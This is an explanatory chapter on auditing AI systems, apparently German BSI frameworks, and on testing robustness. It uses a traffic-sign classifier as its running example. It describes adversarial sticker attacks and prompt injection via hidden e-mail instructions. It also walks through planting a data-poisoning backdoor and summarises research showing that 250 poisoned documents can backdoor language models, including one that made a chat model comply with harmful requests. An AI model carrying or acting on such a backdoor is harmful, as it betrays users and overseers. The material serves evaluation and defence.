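The AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5, should make such borrowing unnecessary. The draft is only in German. The news site heise was reporting on it by 7 July 2026, according to a teaser on finanzen.at's *Vertrauenswürdigkeit von KI-Systemen* (2026), and comments closed on 31 August. According to usd, which announced that it would take part, A5 addresses everyone along the AI value chain, including providers and operators. The first criteria form a base module that is independent of technology and use. The audit method follows C5 and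 ISAE 3000.

The maker of the sign classifier benefits mainly from A5's wider scope. AIC4 applies to cloud services, so it covers the maker's service for map companies but not the classifier in the car's firmware. Under A5, one auditor could examine the development of both, which share training data and a base model. Customers could also compare the maker with suppliers of quite different AI systems, at least on the base module.

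A base module meant for every use cannot contain tests for any particular one. Criteria that fit a chatbot, a credit score and a sign classifier have to concern what all three have in common, such as responsibilities, risk analysis, documentation and monitoring. They do not include a test of whether a sticker on a sign misleads the classifier. The word "base" suggests that the BSI will add modules for particular technologies or uses, and it could draw on the work on automotive requirements and the finance catalogue for two of them. Until it does, an A5 report will probably resemble an AIC4 report more than an audit under the finance catalogue, which combines document review with attacks on the system.

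It is unclear whether A5 will formally replace AIC4. It looks like the natural successor, because it uses the same kind of audit for a wider range of systems and the BSI has stopped updating AIC4. But a cloud provider that needs a report this winter has little choice but to use AIC4, since the draft A5 criteria can still change and customers would have trouble interpreting a report against them. It could sensibly have its AIC4 audit done now and use the A5 draft to look for gaps in its procedures.

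### What an audit proves about a model

SR-02 shows the limits of such an audit most clearly. Suppose the maker's risk analysis includes printed stickers. The team rates the risk as low because survey vehicles photograph each sign several times, and it adds software that reports a class only if most of the photographs agree. Management signs the analysis and reviews it every year. The auditors read it, check the signatures, confirm that the software is in operation and record no deviation. This establishes that the maker considered stickers and carried out its plan, but not that the software protects against them.

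Suppose somebody puts a sticker on a 60 km/h sign, with a pattern computed to make the classifier read 100. The sticker works from most angles, so the classifier makes the same error in most photographs and the wrong limit ends up in the map. The auditors made no mistake, because they never claimed that the classifier would withstand this sticker. A competitor whose specialists had spent two months attacking their own model would have received the same result for SR-02.

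The BSI itself warns customers that the existence of a report does not necessarily mean that robustness, performance, reliability or data quality is appropriate for their application. Customers have to judge this themselves and bear the remaining risk. The warning would apply even if nobody ever attacked the service. An occasional error can be tolerable in a map that displays speed limits to a human driver but would be dangerous in one that controls a lorry's speed, and the maker of the classifier may not know which kind of map its customer produces.

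Auditors still have a reasonable case for process audits. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in the journal Compact, argues that a structured, risk-based approach already allows effective audits, so nobody has to wait for the AI Act's harmonised standards. The audit firm Rödl & Partner (2025) adds that a C5 attestation goes deeper than the certification of a management system. That is fair for a type 2 report, in which auditors test individual controls over months, but the extra depth applies to the controls, not the model. KPMG goes too far in saying that the AI Act defines what providers must achieve and AIC4 shows how. AIC4 is three years older than the act, and a provider can meet SR-02 without learning how robust its model is.

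The best argument for process audits is that they can find problems that tests of the finished model miss. An auditor who discovers that forty people, including a former contractor, can alter the training photographs has found how someone could insert a backdoor, without needing to know its trigger. Such findings also remain useful after retraining, because the same staff will follow the same procedures. And auditors can do this work today using established methods, whereas Berghoff and colleagues found such methods lacking for security.

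A provider can combine the two kinds of evidence by turning a robustness test into a control, but this requires a precise claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors define the claim before they choose a test, including the system's boundary, operating conditions, threats, the attacker's access, metrics and decision criteria. Testing tools should also link each result to the version tested and the claim it supports. Otherwise a provider may run whatever test is available and present the score as evidence of robustness.

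For the sign service, the maker could turn the sticker requirement from its security target into a rule that no model goes into service if stickers made with a named attack succeed on more than 2% of test photographs. SR-02 does not require such a rule, but once it is in the system description, the auditors can test it like any other control. They can repeat the attack on the current model, then pick earlier releases from the log and look for their test results. A release with an attack success rate of 3.1% would be a deviation, and customers would see the figure in the report, but they would still have to judge whether the named attack is strong.

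## Testing robustness against manipulated and unusual inputs

An auditor can confirm that the maker of the sign classifier runs a sticker test before each release, but someone still has to judge whether the test is adequate. Laboratories can choose among several kinds of robustness test. It makes sense to run the least expensive ones first, because if the classifier misreads signs in drizzle, no specialist is needed to show that it fails.

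### Random disturbances

The evaluator takes labelled test photographs, alters copies of them with software, and counts the model's errors on the copies. Typical changes are blur, simulated rain and a rotation by a few degrees. The evaluator does not need the model's weights. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection with 43 classes, has 12,630 test photographs. A small network can classify twenty variants of each, about 250,000 images in total, in minutes. Most of the work is deciding what to simulate, since someone has to justify how much rain the car will meet and check that the artificial rain resembles real rain.

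A pass at this stage supports a statistical claim. Suppose the evaluator draws 3,000 photographs at random from the conditions of use, and the classifier gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% for a failure rate of 0.1% and about 0.25% for a failure rate of 0.2%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

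If no test fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so a bound of 0.01% requires 30,000 tests. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

This bound holds only if the tests are independent. Thirty frames of one sign from the same approach share the weather, the angle and the dirt, so they count for little more than one test. If the 3,000 photographs come from only 100 approaches, the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

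The bound also fails once an attacker picks the inputs. The formula uses the same p for every test because each photograph is drawn at random from the same source, and the result holds for future photographs drawn the same way. An attacker searches for pictures that the classifier misreads, and it hardly matters to him how rare they are among all possible pictures. The failure rate on his inputs can be close to 100%, and 3,000 random tests do not measure it.

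### The study by BSI researchers and LatticeFlow

An early study of traffic signs shows how far the two rates can differ. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on GTSRB's 39,209 training photographs. Three of the researchers were from the BSI and two from LatticeFlow, a Swiss company that tests AI models. One network was a pretrained version of Inception-v3, a well-known image-recognition model, which the team adapted to road signs. It classified 99.0% of the test photographs correctly. The other, a similar but smaller network trained from scratch, reached 97.4%. The team randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured the photographs during training so that the networks would learn to cope with such changes.

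For each kind of change, the researchers set a range, such as rotations of up to 15 degrees, and searched it for a version of each photograph that the network misclassified. They counted a photograph as robust if they found none. The robustness score is the share of robust photographs among those the network classified correctly before any change. Since the search can miss a harmful change, the score is an upper limit on the true robustness.

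Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation and simple colour changes. The smaller network did worse when the team rescaled the photographs. When the researchers could change a few pixels by any amount, they fooled it on more than a third of the photographs. Scores in these basic tests were lowest when the researchers changed every pixel slightly. The smaller network was robust on about half the photographs and the pretrained one on virtually none, although the pretrained network was more accurate. Its higher input resolution may explain part of the difference, since a larger picture has more pixels to change.

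Changes that imitate real road conditions were harder for the networks than simplified versions of those changes. Both networks handled a uniform change in brightness well, but their scores fell sharply when some parts of the sign became brighter and others darker, as happens with shadows and reflections. Scores were also very low for a single sticker of varying position, size and angle. These were ordinary stickers of the kind people leave on signs in cities, not patterns computed to fool the networks.

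The team also combined changes. Of the photographs, 94.7% survived shifting and 93.0% survived scaling, but only 85.5% survived both at once. At least 87.7% must have passed both single tests, so at least 2.2% failed only when the changes were combined. An evaluator who tests rain and darkness separately can therefore miss errors that occur only on a rainy night.

The researchers call the use of such brittle models in safety- and security-relevant applications "audacious". They also note that they trained both networks with very limited resources and that car makers' models are probably more robust. The scores are now out of date, but the method is still a sensible way to begin. It can also show the maker where to improve the training data, because the errors clustered in recognisable conditions such as direct sunlight. The study covered targeted attacks only to a limited extent, and those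 need different tools.

### Searching for the worst input

An evaluator who has the model's weights can use an evasion attack to search for the worst input. At each step, the program shifts every pixel slightly to make a wrong classification more likely, and cuts back any change that exceeds a set limit. The limit is often 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The BSI illustrates the result with a diagram on its website, in which a model classifies a stop sign as a 100 km/h speed limit.

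The laboratory needs the complete model for this test and someone who knows how these attacks go wrong. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a single manipulated picture takes dozens of passes forward and backward through the network. At 100 steps per picture, the GTSRB test set requires about 1.3 million such passes, which is manageable on one graphics card. Larger networks need more computing. To save computing time, the paper attacked only a quarter of the test pictures, and it measured accuracies about half a percentage point higher than those on the public leaderboard. That difference is harmless in research, but in an evaluation it could turn a fail into a pass, so the test report should state how many pictures the laboratory attacked.

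A manipulated picture that the classifier misreads proves a weakness, and anyone can check it. A passed test shows only that this attack, with these settings, found no such picture. Researchers have therefore settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. But a defence can be tuned to pass a fixed set, and defences that pass AutoAttack often fail against testers who study them and adapt their attacks. The 2021 study already noted that researchers had broken many published defences. The maker should describe its defence to the laboratory, and the contract should leave time for attacks that are not on any list.

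Evaluators can check their own attack by increasing the permitted change to the input. If accuracy hardly falls as the change grows, the attack is probably faulty and the classifier less robust than it appears. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracy under AutoAttack for small networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. With one standard training method, accuracy was 23.78% at a change of 8/255, 10.93% at 16/255 and 4.13% at 32/255. With a faster training method, it was 22.68% at 8/255 but 0.00% at 32/255.

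### Attacks without the weights

Without the weights, the evaluator can send altered pictures to the component, observe its answers and keep the changes that bring it closer to an error. The evaluator can also attack a substitute model and try the resulting pictures on the component. The first method requires the running component and many attempts per picture. If the interface accepts 30 pictures a minute, 5,000 attempts take almost three hours. A substitute takes more preparation, but the evaluator can then compute any number of pictures without using the component.

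Makers may want to accept only tests without access to the model's weights, since these keep the weights secret and usually produce better results. Such a test may be realistic for an outside attacker on the cloud service from the audit example. It is not realistic for the classifier in a car, because an attacker can buy a control unit and try to read out the firmware. Passing the test then shows little beyond robustness against attackers who have not yet extracted the weights.

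Even a laboratory that has the model's weights should also run attacks that do not use them, as a check. Some defences distort the gradients that guide attacks using the weights without making the model more robust. If an attack without the weights finds more errors than one with them, the evaluators should fix the attack that uses the weights before they report any figures.

### Stickers on real signs

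A sticker attack has to work through a camera, from several distances and in changing light. The 8/255 limit on pixel changes does not apply to it. Evaluators usually compute the pattern on a model, simulating many viewing angles, then print it, put it on a sign and drive past. They need a test track or closed road, real signs and a camera that meets the assumptions in the security target. Printing costs little, but designing the stickers can take specialists weeks.

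Testers should also film signs with plain stickers of the same size as those carrying the computed pattern. If a white square causes as many errors as the pattern, the classifier has trouble with covered signs in general, and the maker can probably improve it with more training photographs.

Published attack success rates are a poor guide to how well a product will resist attacks. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) criticise their field for repeating the same experiments on the same few research networks. They also tested other common designs and found the usual research networks more susceptible. A manufacturer can't conclude from this that its own network is safe, and a laboratory learns very little from copying a sticker from an old article and seeing the attack fail.

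The statistics used for the random tests also apply here, but only to the stickers and filming conditions tested. The invented requirement from the security target allowed stickers to succeed on at most 2% of approaches. To claim this with 95% confidence, the evaluators need 149 approaches without a success. If they film 150 and the sticker works on three, the measured rate is exactly 2%, but the true rate could be about 5%. Even 149 approaches without a success do not make it less likely that a better designer will come up with a sticker that works on half of all approaches.

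### Proving that no harmful change exists

Formal verification replaces the search for a harmful change with a proof that there is none. The evaluator chooses a picture and a range around it, for example all pictures that differ from it by at most 2/255 per colour value. The program then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take for any picture in the range. If the score for "stop" is always between 4.1 and 6.0 and no other class can score above 3.8, this proves that no picture in the range can change the answer.

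The calculated score ranges often overlap because the limits are rough estimates that widen from layer to layer. The program then splits the problem into two smaller ones, for example according to whether a particular neuron is active, and calculates tighter limits for each. Each split can double the number of cases, so 20 splits can produce about a million. The program ends by proving robustness, finding a picture that the network misclassifies, or running out of time without an answer.

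An annual competition gives a fair impression of the state of verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on seven programs that competed on 16 regular and 9 additional sets of problems. Correct answers earned 10 points, timeouts earned none, and wrong answers lost 150, a sensible penalty because a false proof is worse than none. α,β-CROWN, from a team around the University of Illinois, won ahead of NeuralSAT from George Mason University and PyRAT from the French research centre CEA.

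The organisers allowed at most six hours per set of problems on a single rented machine, which is 3.6 minutes per photograph for a set of 100. At that limit, all 12,630 GTSRB test photographs could take up to 32 days, although a laboratory can rent more machines. Network size is a bigger obstacle than time. Fewer than half the participating teams voted to include problems built on VGG-16, which has well over 100 million weights, in the regular group, so they were only in the additional one. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

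*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) studied small traffic-sign networks instead, with weights that take only two values. These networks are designed for devices with little computing power, and their size also brings them closer to what verification programs can handle. The maker of the example classifier could consider such a network if it reads signs accurately enough.

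Most verification programs work with small pixel changes, and even rotations are hard to verify, according to the 2021 study, so many proofs can still give a false sense of security about attacks with stickers. The maker also has to verify the version it ships, because a proof for the unrounded network does not automatically hold if the car's chip uses rounded weights.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides robustness guarantees for networks that are too large for formal verification. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them, and takes the most frequent answer. The guarantee applies to this majority vote and not to the original network, so a car that relies on it must use the same procedure when classifying images.

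It rests on a simple idea. An attacker who changes the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies a little. If the noise is wide compared with the shift, the old and new clouds largely overlap, and the share of votes for the right class can fall only so far. Let σ be the size of the noise, p a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top class, and Φ the standard normal distribution function. After a change of length d, the probability of the top class is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The class keeps its majority while this value is above one half, which gives the guaranteed radius

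R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. No change shorter than that can alter the vote.

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a length of 0.64 allows every value to change by about 3 of 255 steps. In a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the pretrained network in the 2021 study, it allows only about a third of a step. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1, which already gives a length of 1.73, so a sticker is far outside the guarantee.

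The evaluator has to estimate p from a sample. Suppose 3,000 noisy copies of a photograph all get the answer "stop". By the earlier calculation, any other answer has a probability of at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. So p is at least 0.999, and the radius rises to about 1.55. The bound is valid here because the program draws the noise and the attacker cannot influence it. At 95% confidence, however, up to one guarantee in twenty could be wrong, so a laboratory should require a much stricter level.

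More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes signs harder to recognise, which lowers p, so the network has to learn to read noisy pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. It reports guaranteed accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and for which the guarantee covers a stated change. For a small change, measured by the sum of the individual changes, one method's guaranteed accuracy was 10.2% after ordinary training and 69.8% after training with noise. A maker is therefore unlikely to get useful guarantees by adding smoothing to a finished model trained without noise.

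The main drawback is that one answer takes hundreds or thousands of classifications. That is acceptable in a laboratory, but a car has to read a sign in a fraction of a second. The same paper proposes a method that replaces much of the sampling with calculation and makes certification nearly ten times faster.

### Tested and guaranteed accuracy today

The best accuracy measured under attack and the best accuracy guaranteed by formal verification are still far apart. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) evaluates 186 robust image classifiers from a public leaderboard. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table below gives the guaranteed accuracies reported in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), including some for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

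| Data and permitted change per value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, most robust model in *VanillaBench* | 93.6% | 75.28% | none given |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, model trained for verification | 53.69% | none given | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, model trained for verification | 79.21% | none given | 65.08% |
| MNIST, 0.3 (about 76/255), model trained for verification | 98.85% | none given | 93.98% |

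The figures for 8/255 are almost 40 points apart, but they belong to different models. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robustness, since a better attack might find more errors, while guaranteed accuracy is a lower limit. The first model's true robustness is therefore at most 75.28%, and the second's is at least 35.84%. Developers who want a proof choose networks and training methods that make the calculation easy, but this greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. The second model misclassifies almost half of all images even without an attack. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), another family of methods, which limits how fast a network's output can change, achieves the highest guaranteed accuracy at 8/255.

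Proofs can also understate the robustness of a single model. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares the guaranteed radius with the smallest change an optimised search found that breaks the model. For networks that estimate how far a digit is rotated, that change was on average 3.4 times as large as the guaranteed radius. The paper also reports that the true robustness of classifiers is often at least twice what the proofs guarantee. Weak searches could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) finds tested robustness well above guaranteed robustness for small changes, although it measures the two in different units. In the same paper, doubling the noise raised guaranteed accuracy at a large radius from 5.4% to 24.8% on ImageNet, a large collection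 of everyday photographs, but only from 8.5% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10.

Robust models are also less accurate on unmanipulated inputs. Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same design and found that the robust models were 7.92 percentage points less accurate on average. On ImageNet the average loss was 8.52 points. Papers on new defences rarely report this loss, so a buyer who reads "84% accuracy" can't tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by two points or ten. A laboratory should ask the maker for the accuracy of the same network without the defence.

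None of these figures is for road signs. Signs have bold shapes and standard colours, which should make them easier to classify than the cats and aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, but their 43 classes leave more room for confusion than CIFAR-10's ten. A CIFAR-10 result therefore does not show how robust a sign classifier is.

### Language models

Language models have no comparable guarantee. The permitted change to an image can be expressed as a number that a program can use in calculations. No useful equivalent exists for text, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in many ways and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

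The BSI published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice* in November 2025. The BSI uses the term "evasion attack" for any manipulated input at run time, including prompt injection and attempts to make a model break its rules. The guidance is meant for developers and IT managers who run a pretrained model such as OpenAI's GPT, according to *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025). The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes the BSI's warning that "currently there is no single bullet proof solution".

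According to the summary in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), the agency collected the countermeasures from public sources and checked that existing tools or software libraries already contain them. It added a checklist and does not claim that the collection is complete. Hussain's *BSI*, a blog article for the cloud company ayedo, describes the measures at four levels. At the model level, filters check inputs and outputs, markers separate the operator's instructions from the material the model works on, and developers can train the model to resist attacks. Measures at the second level isolate the model from other parts of the system and give it as few rights as possible. At the third level, system design can help, for example when one model reads untrusted text and a separate one, which never sees that text, decides on actions. The fourth level consists of organisational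 rules, such as a plan for handling incidents.

According to Hussain, the BSI recommends restricting the model's actions to the minimum, labelling the data and actions that come from the model, and keeping instructions and data apart in the prompt. For an evaluator, restricting actions is the most valuable of these measures. In the earlier example of a public authority with an assistant for incoming mail, the evaluators could send 300 e-mails with hidden instructions. If the assistant obeyed none, the failure rate for e-mails of this kind would be at most about 1%. Even a rate that low would be a risk, because an attacker can write a new e-mail every minute. If the assistant has no technical means of sending e-mail, the evaluators can confirm with an ordinary check of access rights that it cannot forward the mailbox. They still have to test whether a hidden instruction can distort the summary.

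The joint paper by the BSI and ANSSI takes the same direction. It applies zero trust, the principle that no user or component gets access merely because it is already inside the system. ANSSI's page *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) lists three of the paper's recommendations, which are to limit the system's access rights, make its decisions transparent and keep critical decisions under human supervision. The paper had appeared by August 2025, when Privacy Daily reported on it in *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025), wrongly naming the French data protection authority as co-author.

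Human supervision is the hardest of the three to assess. An official who has to approve 200 actions a day will soon approve them without reading. An evaluator could slip a few harmful requests into the queue and count how many the official stops.

### Setting the pass mark

The law sets no pass mark for any of these tests, so the maker of the sign classifier needs another basis for one. Average accuracy under attack is a bad choice because it treats all errors alike. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* sorts confusions between signs into three levels of severity. Mistaking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing is harmless (level 0), some errors have minor effects (level 1), and reading a limit of 30 as 80 may cause a serious accident (level 2). Suppose stickers fool one classifier on 4% of approaches, always by turning 30 into 80, and another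 on 10%, always by mixing up the two crossing signs. The first classifier has the higher average accuracy, although only its errors are dangerous. A better pass mark would allow very few level 2 errors and more level 1 errors, and would only require the maker to report level 0 errors.

The pass mark also needs to include a minimum accuracy for ordinary driving. If a defence lowers accuracy by one percentage point, a driver who passes 50 signs a day gets an extra misreading every two days. Most drivers will never encounter a sticker designed to fool the classifier, so a strict pass mark for attacks alone could make the average journey less safe. The argument for some strictness is that one sticker design can work on every car with the same classifier, whereas misreadings caused by dirt are scattered.

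Some makers will let the classifier reject inputs that it cannot classify with confidence. The 2021 study suggested this option for inputs that nobody can verify, and Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar one by simulating camera failures in pictures of traffic signs. Their detectors rejected a large share of the pictures that the classifier would have misread, but also some that it would have read correctly. A classifier that rejects every picture makes no dangerous errors, so the pass mark must also limit rejections.

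The pass mark should apply to the statistical upper limit of the failure rate, not the measured rate. Otherwise a maker could meet a 2% pass mark with 20 approaches that happened to produce no failures, when the true rate might be almost 14%.

Every candidate for setting the pass thresholds in robustness tests has a drawback. The manufacturer knows the product best but has the strongest interest in a low threshold, and the testing laboratory works for the manufacturer. Standards committees have expertise, but much of it comes from the companies that will have to pass. The BSI knows the attacks, and its 2022 study *Security of AI-Systems* included best-practice guidelines for certifying and verifying neural networks. But as a cybersecurity agency, it has no particular authority to decide how many errors, such as misread speed limits, society should accept.

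Two authorities could reasonably share the decision. The authority that approves vehicles could set the tolerable rate of dangerous errors, as it does for other parts of a car. The BSI could specify the attacks, the minimum effort and the required confidence, and revise them every year. The maker could then choose how to meet these requirements, and the laboratory would only have to measure. This division also fits the 2021 study's call for concrete test criteria and compulsory compliance. In October 2026, mobiFlip reported that the government's plans include common security standards and reliable test procedures for AI.

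Makers will train their models against exactly the attacks on a published list. The BSI could reduce this effect by reserving part of the laboratory's time, perhaps a third, for attacks the evaluators choose. Results would then differ between laboratories, which certification normally tries to avoid. For a sticker test, this seems acceptable because attackers will not keep to the list either.

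## Checking training data and looking for hidden functions

The sticker tests in the previous section only show how the classifier reacts to marks that the evaluators designed, so they would miss a backdoor unless one of those marks happened to be the trigger. To find out whether somebody has built unwanted behaviour into a model, an evaluator has to examine the training data, the finished weights and the training process. The data are the best place to start, because a person can judge whether a photograph matches its label but cannot tell what a weight does by looking at it.

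### From a quality criterion to a measured value

QUAIDAL is the BSI's catalogue for the quality of training data. The BSI announced the draft on 1 July 2025, naming providers of high-risk AI systems as the main audience and inviting comments. According to heise online's *Data quality*, the catalogue contains ten criteria, including representativeness and diversity, and connects them to 143 metrics and methods. Between the criteria and the metrics and methods are building blocks, which make a criterion concrete, and measures that a development team can carry out. The table shows all four levels for the representativeness criterion, using invented entries for the example classifier.

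| Level | Example for the sign classifier |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The photographs represent the signs that the car will meet |
| Building block | The collection covers all light conditions in which the car may drive |
| Measure | Staff record whether each photograph shows day or night, and compare the result with test drives |
| Metric | Share of night photographs in the collection, divided by the share of signs met at night |

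Suppose test drives show that the car meets 18% of its signs in the dark, but only 2,400 of the maker's 40,000 training photographs (6%) show night scenes. The metric is 6 divided by 18, or about 0.33. If the maker has set a minimum of 0.8, the collection fails, and the maker needs about 3,930 more night photographs. Alternatively, it could count each existing one 2.7 times in training, since QUAIDAL allows deliberate weighting of subgroups. That would satisfy the formula, but the model would still train on the same 2,400 night scenes.

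Measured values still need interpretation. ETSI's technical report TR 104 180 defines 18 metrics for data quality, each with a formula. According to Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (2026), the metrics' developers tried them on a well-known US census data set, in which about 31% of men but only about 11% of women count as high earners. The report treats this gap as a warning sign for bias. But a census that correctly records unequal pay may be representative, so AI developers have to decide whether representativeness or avoiding bias matters more for the intended use.

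Most of these criteria concern quality, not deliberate manipulation. ETSI's metrics fall into four groups (basic correctness, usability, fairness and privacy), none of which deals with manipulation. According to DIN, the planned European standard on data sets, prEN 18284, lists representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Heise online reports that the BSI considers resistance to manipulation equally important. Unlike representativeness, which can be calculated from the data set, resistance to manipulation depends on who could change the data and whether anyone would notice.

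Quality metrics can look good on poisoned data. If an attacker adds 80 mislabelled photographs to the 40,000, about 99.8% of the labels can still be right, and photographs of signs with stickers on them make the collection more diverse.

Two quality checks do help against an attacker: checking that labels are accurate and that each item can be traced to its source. Someone who checks 2,000 random photographs will find about four of the 80 mislabelled ones. These look like ordinary mistakes until the checker sees that all four came from the same supplier.

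### How a backdoor gets into the classifier

Suppose the attacker works for a company that photographs signs for the maker. He repeats the earlier sticky-note attack by delivering 80 pictures of stop signs with a small yellow mark, each labelled "speed limit 100". The BSI notes that such attacks are more likely if the data or a pretrained model comes from an outside source.

The 80 pictures show stop signs but are labelled "speed limit 100". During training, the algorithm can reduce the error on them only by using a feature that distinguishes them from ordinary stop signs, and the mark is the only such feature they share. It therefore strengthens the weights that connect a small yellow patch with "speed limit 100" until this connection outweighs the red octagon and the lettering. The connection has no effect on stop signs without the mark.

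The classifier might read 190 of 200 marked stop signs as "speed limit 100" and still be as accurate on the maker's unmarked test photographs as one trained on clean data.

To use the backdoor, the attacker only has to put the mark on a real sign. He needs no access to the car and no computation. He can also make accidental discovery less likely by supplying marked pictures of other signs with correct labels, which teaches the classifier to ignore the mark except on stop signs. Each yearly retraining plants the backdoor again as long as his photographs stay in the collection.

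A person who looks at one of the 80 pictures will see that the label is wrong. *Image scaling attacks* demonstrates, on traffic-sign data, a way to hide such a mismatch from a human checker. Cameras deliver larger pictures than a classifier accepts, so software scales them down first, and simple scaling methods use only some of the pixels. An attacker who changes only those pixels can produce a picture that shows a correctly labelled sign at full size but something different after scaling. Analysing the picture's frequencies can reveal the manipulation but sometimes flags harmless pictures. A simple precaution is to have staff check the pictures after scaling, as the model receives them.

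### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe. A model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or parts of words) would need hundreds of millions of poisoned tokens even at 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the data. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

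They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed keyword and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The models were supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the keyword and to behave normally otherwise. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

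To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave each model 300 texts with and without the keyword and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An increase above 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at the end of training for all four model sizes. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

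The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other behaviours. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The researchers planted this second backdoor during fine-tuning, and its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

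An evaluator therefore has almost no chance of finding the poisoned documents through random checks of a large training set. If the clean documents in the largest model's training data were as long as the poisoned ones, about one document in 620,000 would be poisoned. By the rule from the previous section, an inspector would have to read almost 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Automatic filters would easily catch random gibberish, but Souly and colleagues point to other work in which the text the attacker wants never appears in the training data.

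Anthropic says it is unclear whether the experiment's pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert faults into code or bypass safety rules. The team did not test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor slowly, by an amount that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

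Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting any poisoned document into the training data, not the number of documents, because anyone who could guarantee that one poisoned web page is included could make that page longer. Getting documents in is difficult for an outsider, but the photographer in the example can already do this. The experiment did not include image classifiers, so its figure of 250 documents does not show how many photographs he would need. It is still a reason to distrust any argument that a data set is safe because the attacker controls only a tiny share of it.

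### Searching the finished model

If the evaluators cannot rely on the training data, they can search the model for a backdoor trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists Neural Cleanse, ABS and PICCOLO among the methods that reconstruct a trigger from the deployed model.

Neural Cleanse, the simplest to explain, looks for the smallest patch that turns pictures of all other signs into a given class t. Let x be a picture, p a pattern, f the classifier, and m a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. The program adjusts m and p to minimise, over many pictures,

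loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|.

The first term is small if the model assigns the patched pictures to class t, and the second is small if the patch is small. The number λ sets the balance between them. Without a backdoor, the patch has to cover much of the sign, practically painting another sign over it, whereas with a backdoor, a patch the size of the yellow mark is enough. The program repeats the search for all 43 classes and flags any whose patch is unusually small.

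The threshold for "unusually small" determines how often the program raises false alarms. Suppose the sizes in a clean model follow a bell curve and the program flags every class more than two standard deviations below the average. Each class then has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, and with 43 independent classes the chance of at least one is about 63%. At three standard deviations that chance falls to about 6%, but the program will miss larger triggers.

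The search also assumes that the trigger works on every sign. The photographer's mark works only on stop signs, so no small patch will make the model classify all the other signs as "speed limit 100". The evaluators would have to search each pair of source and target classes separately, which makes 1,806 searches instead of 43. At five minutes per search, this takes more than six days instead of less than four hours, which is still practical for a component in a car.

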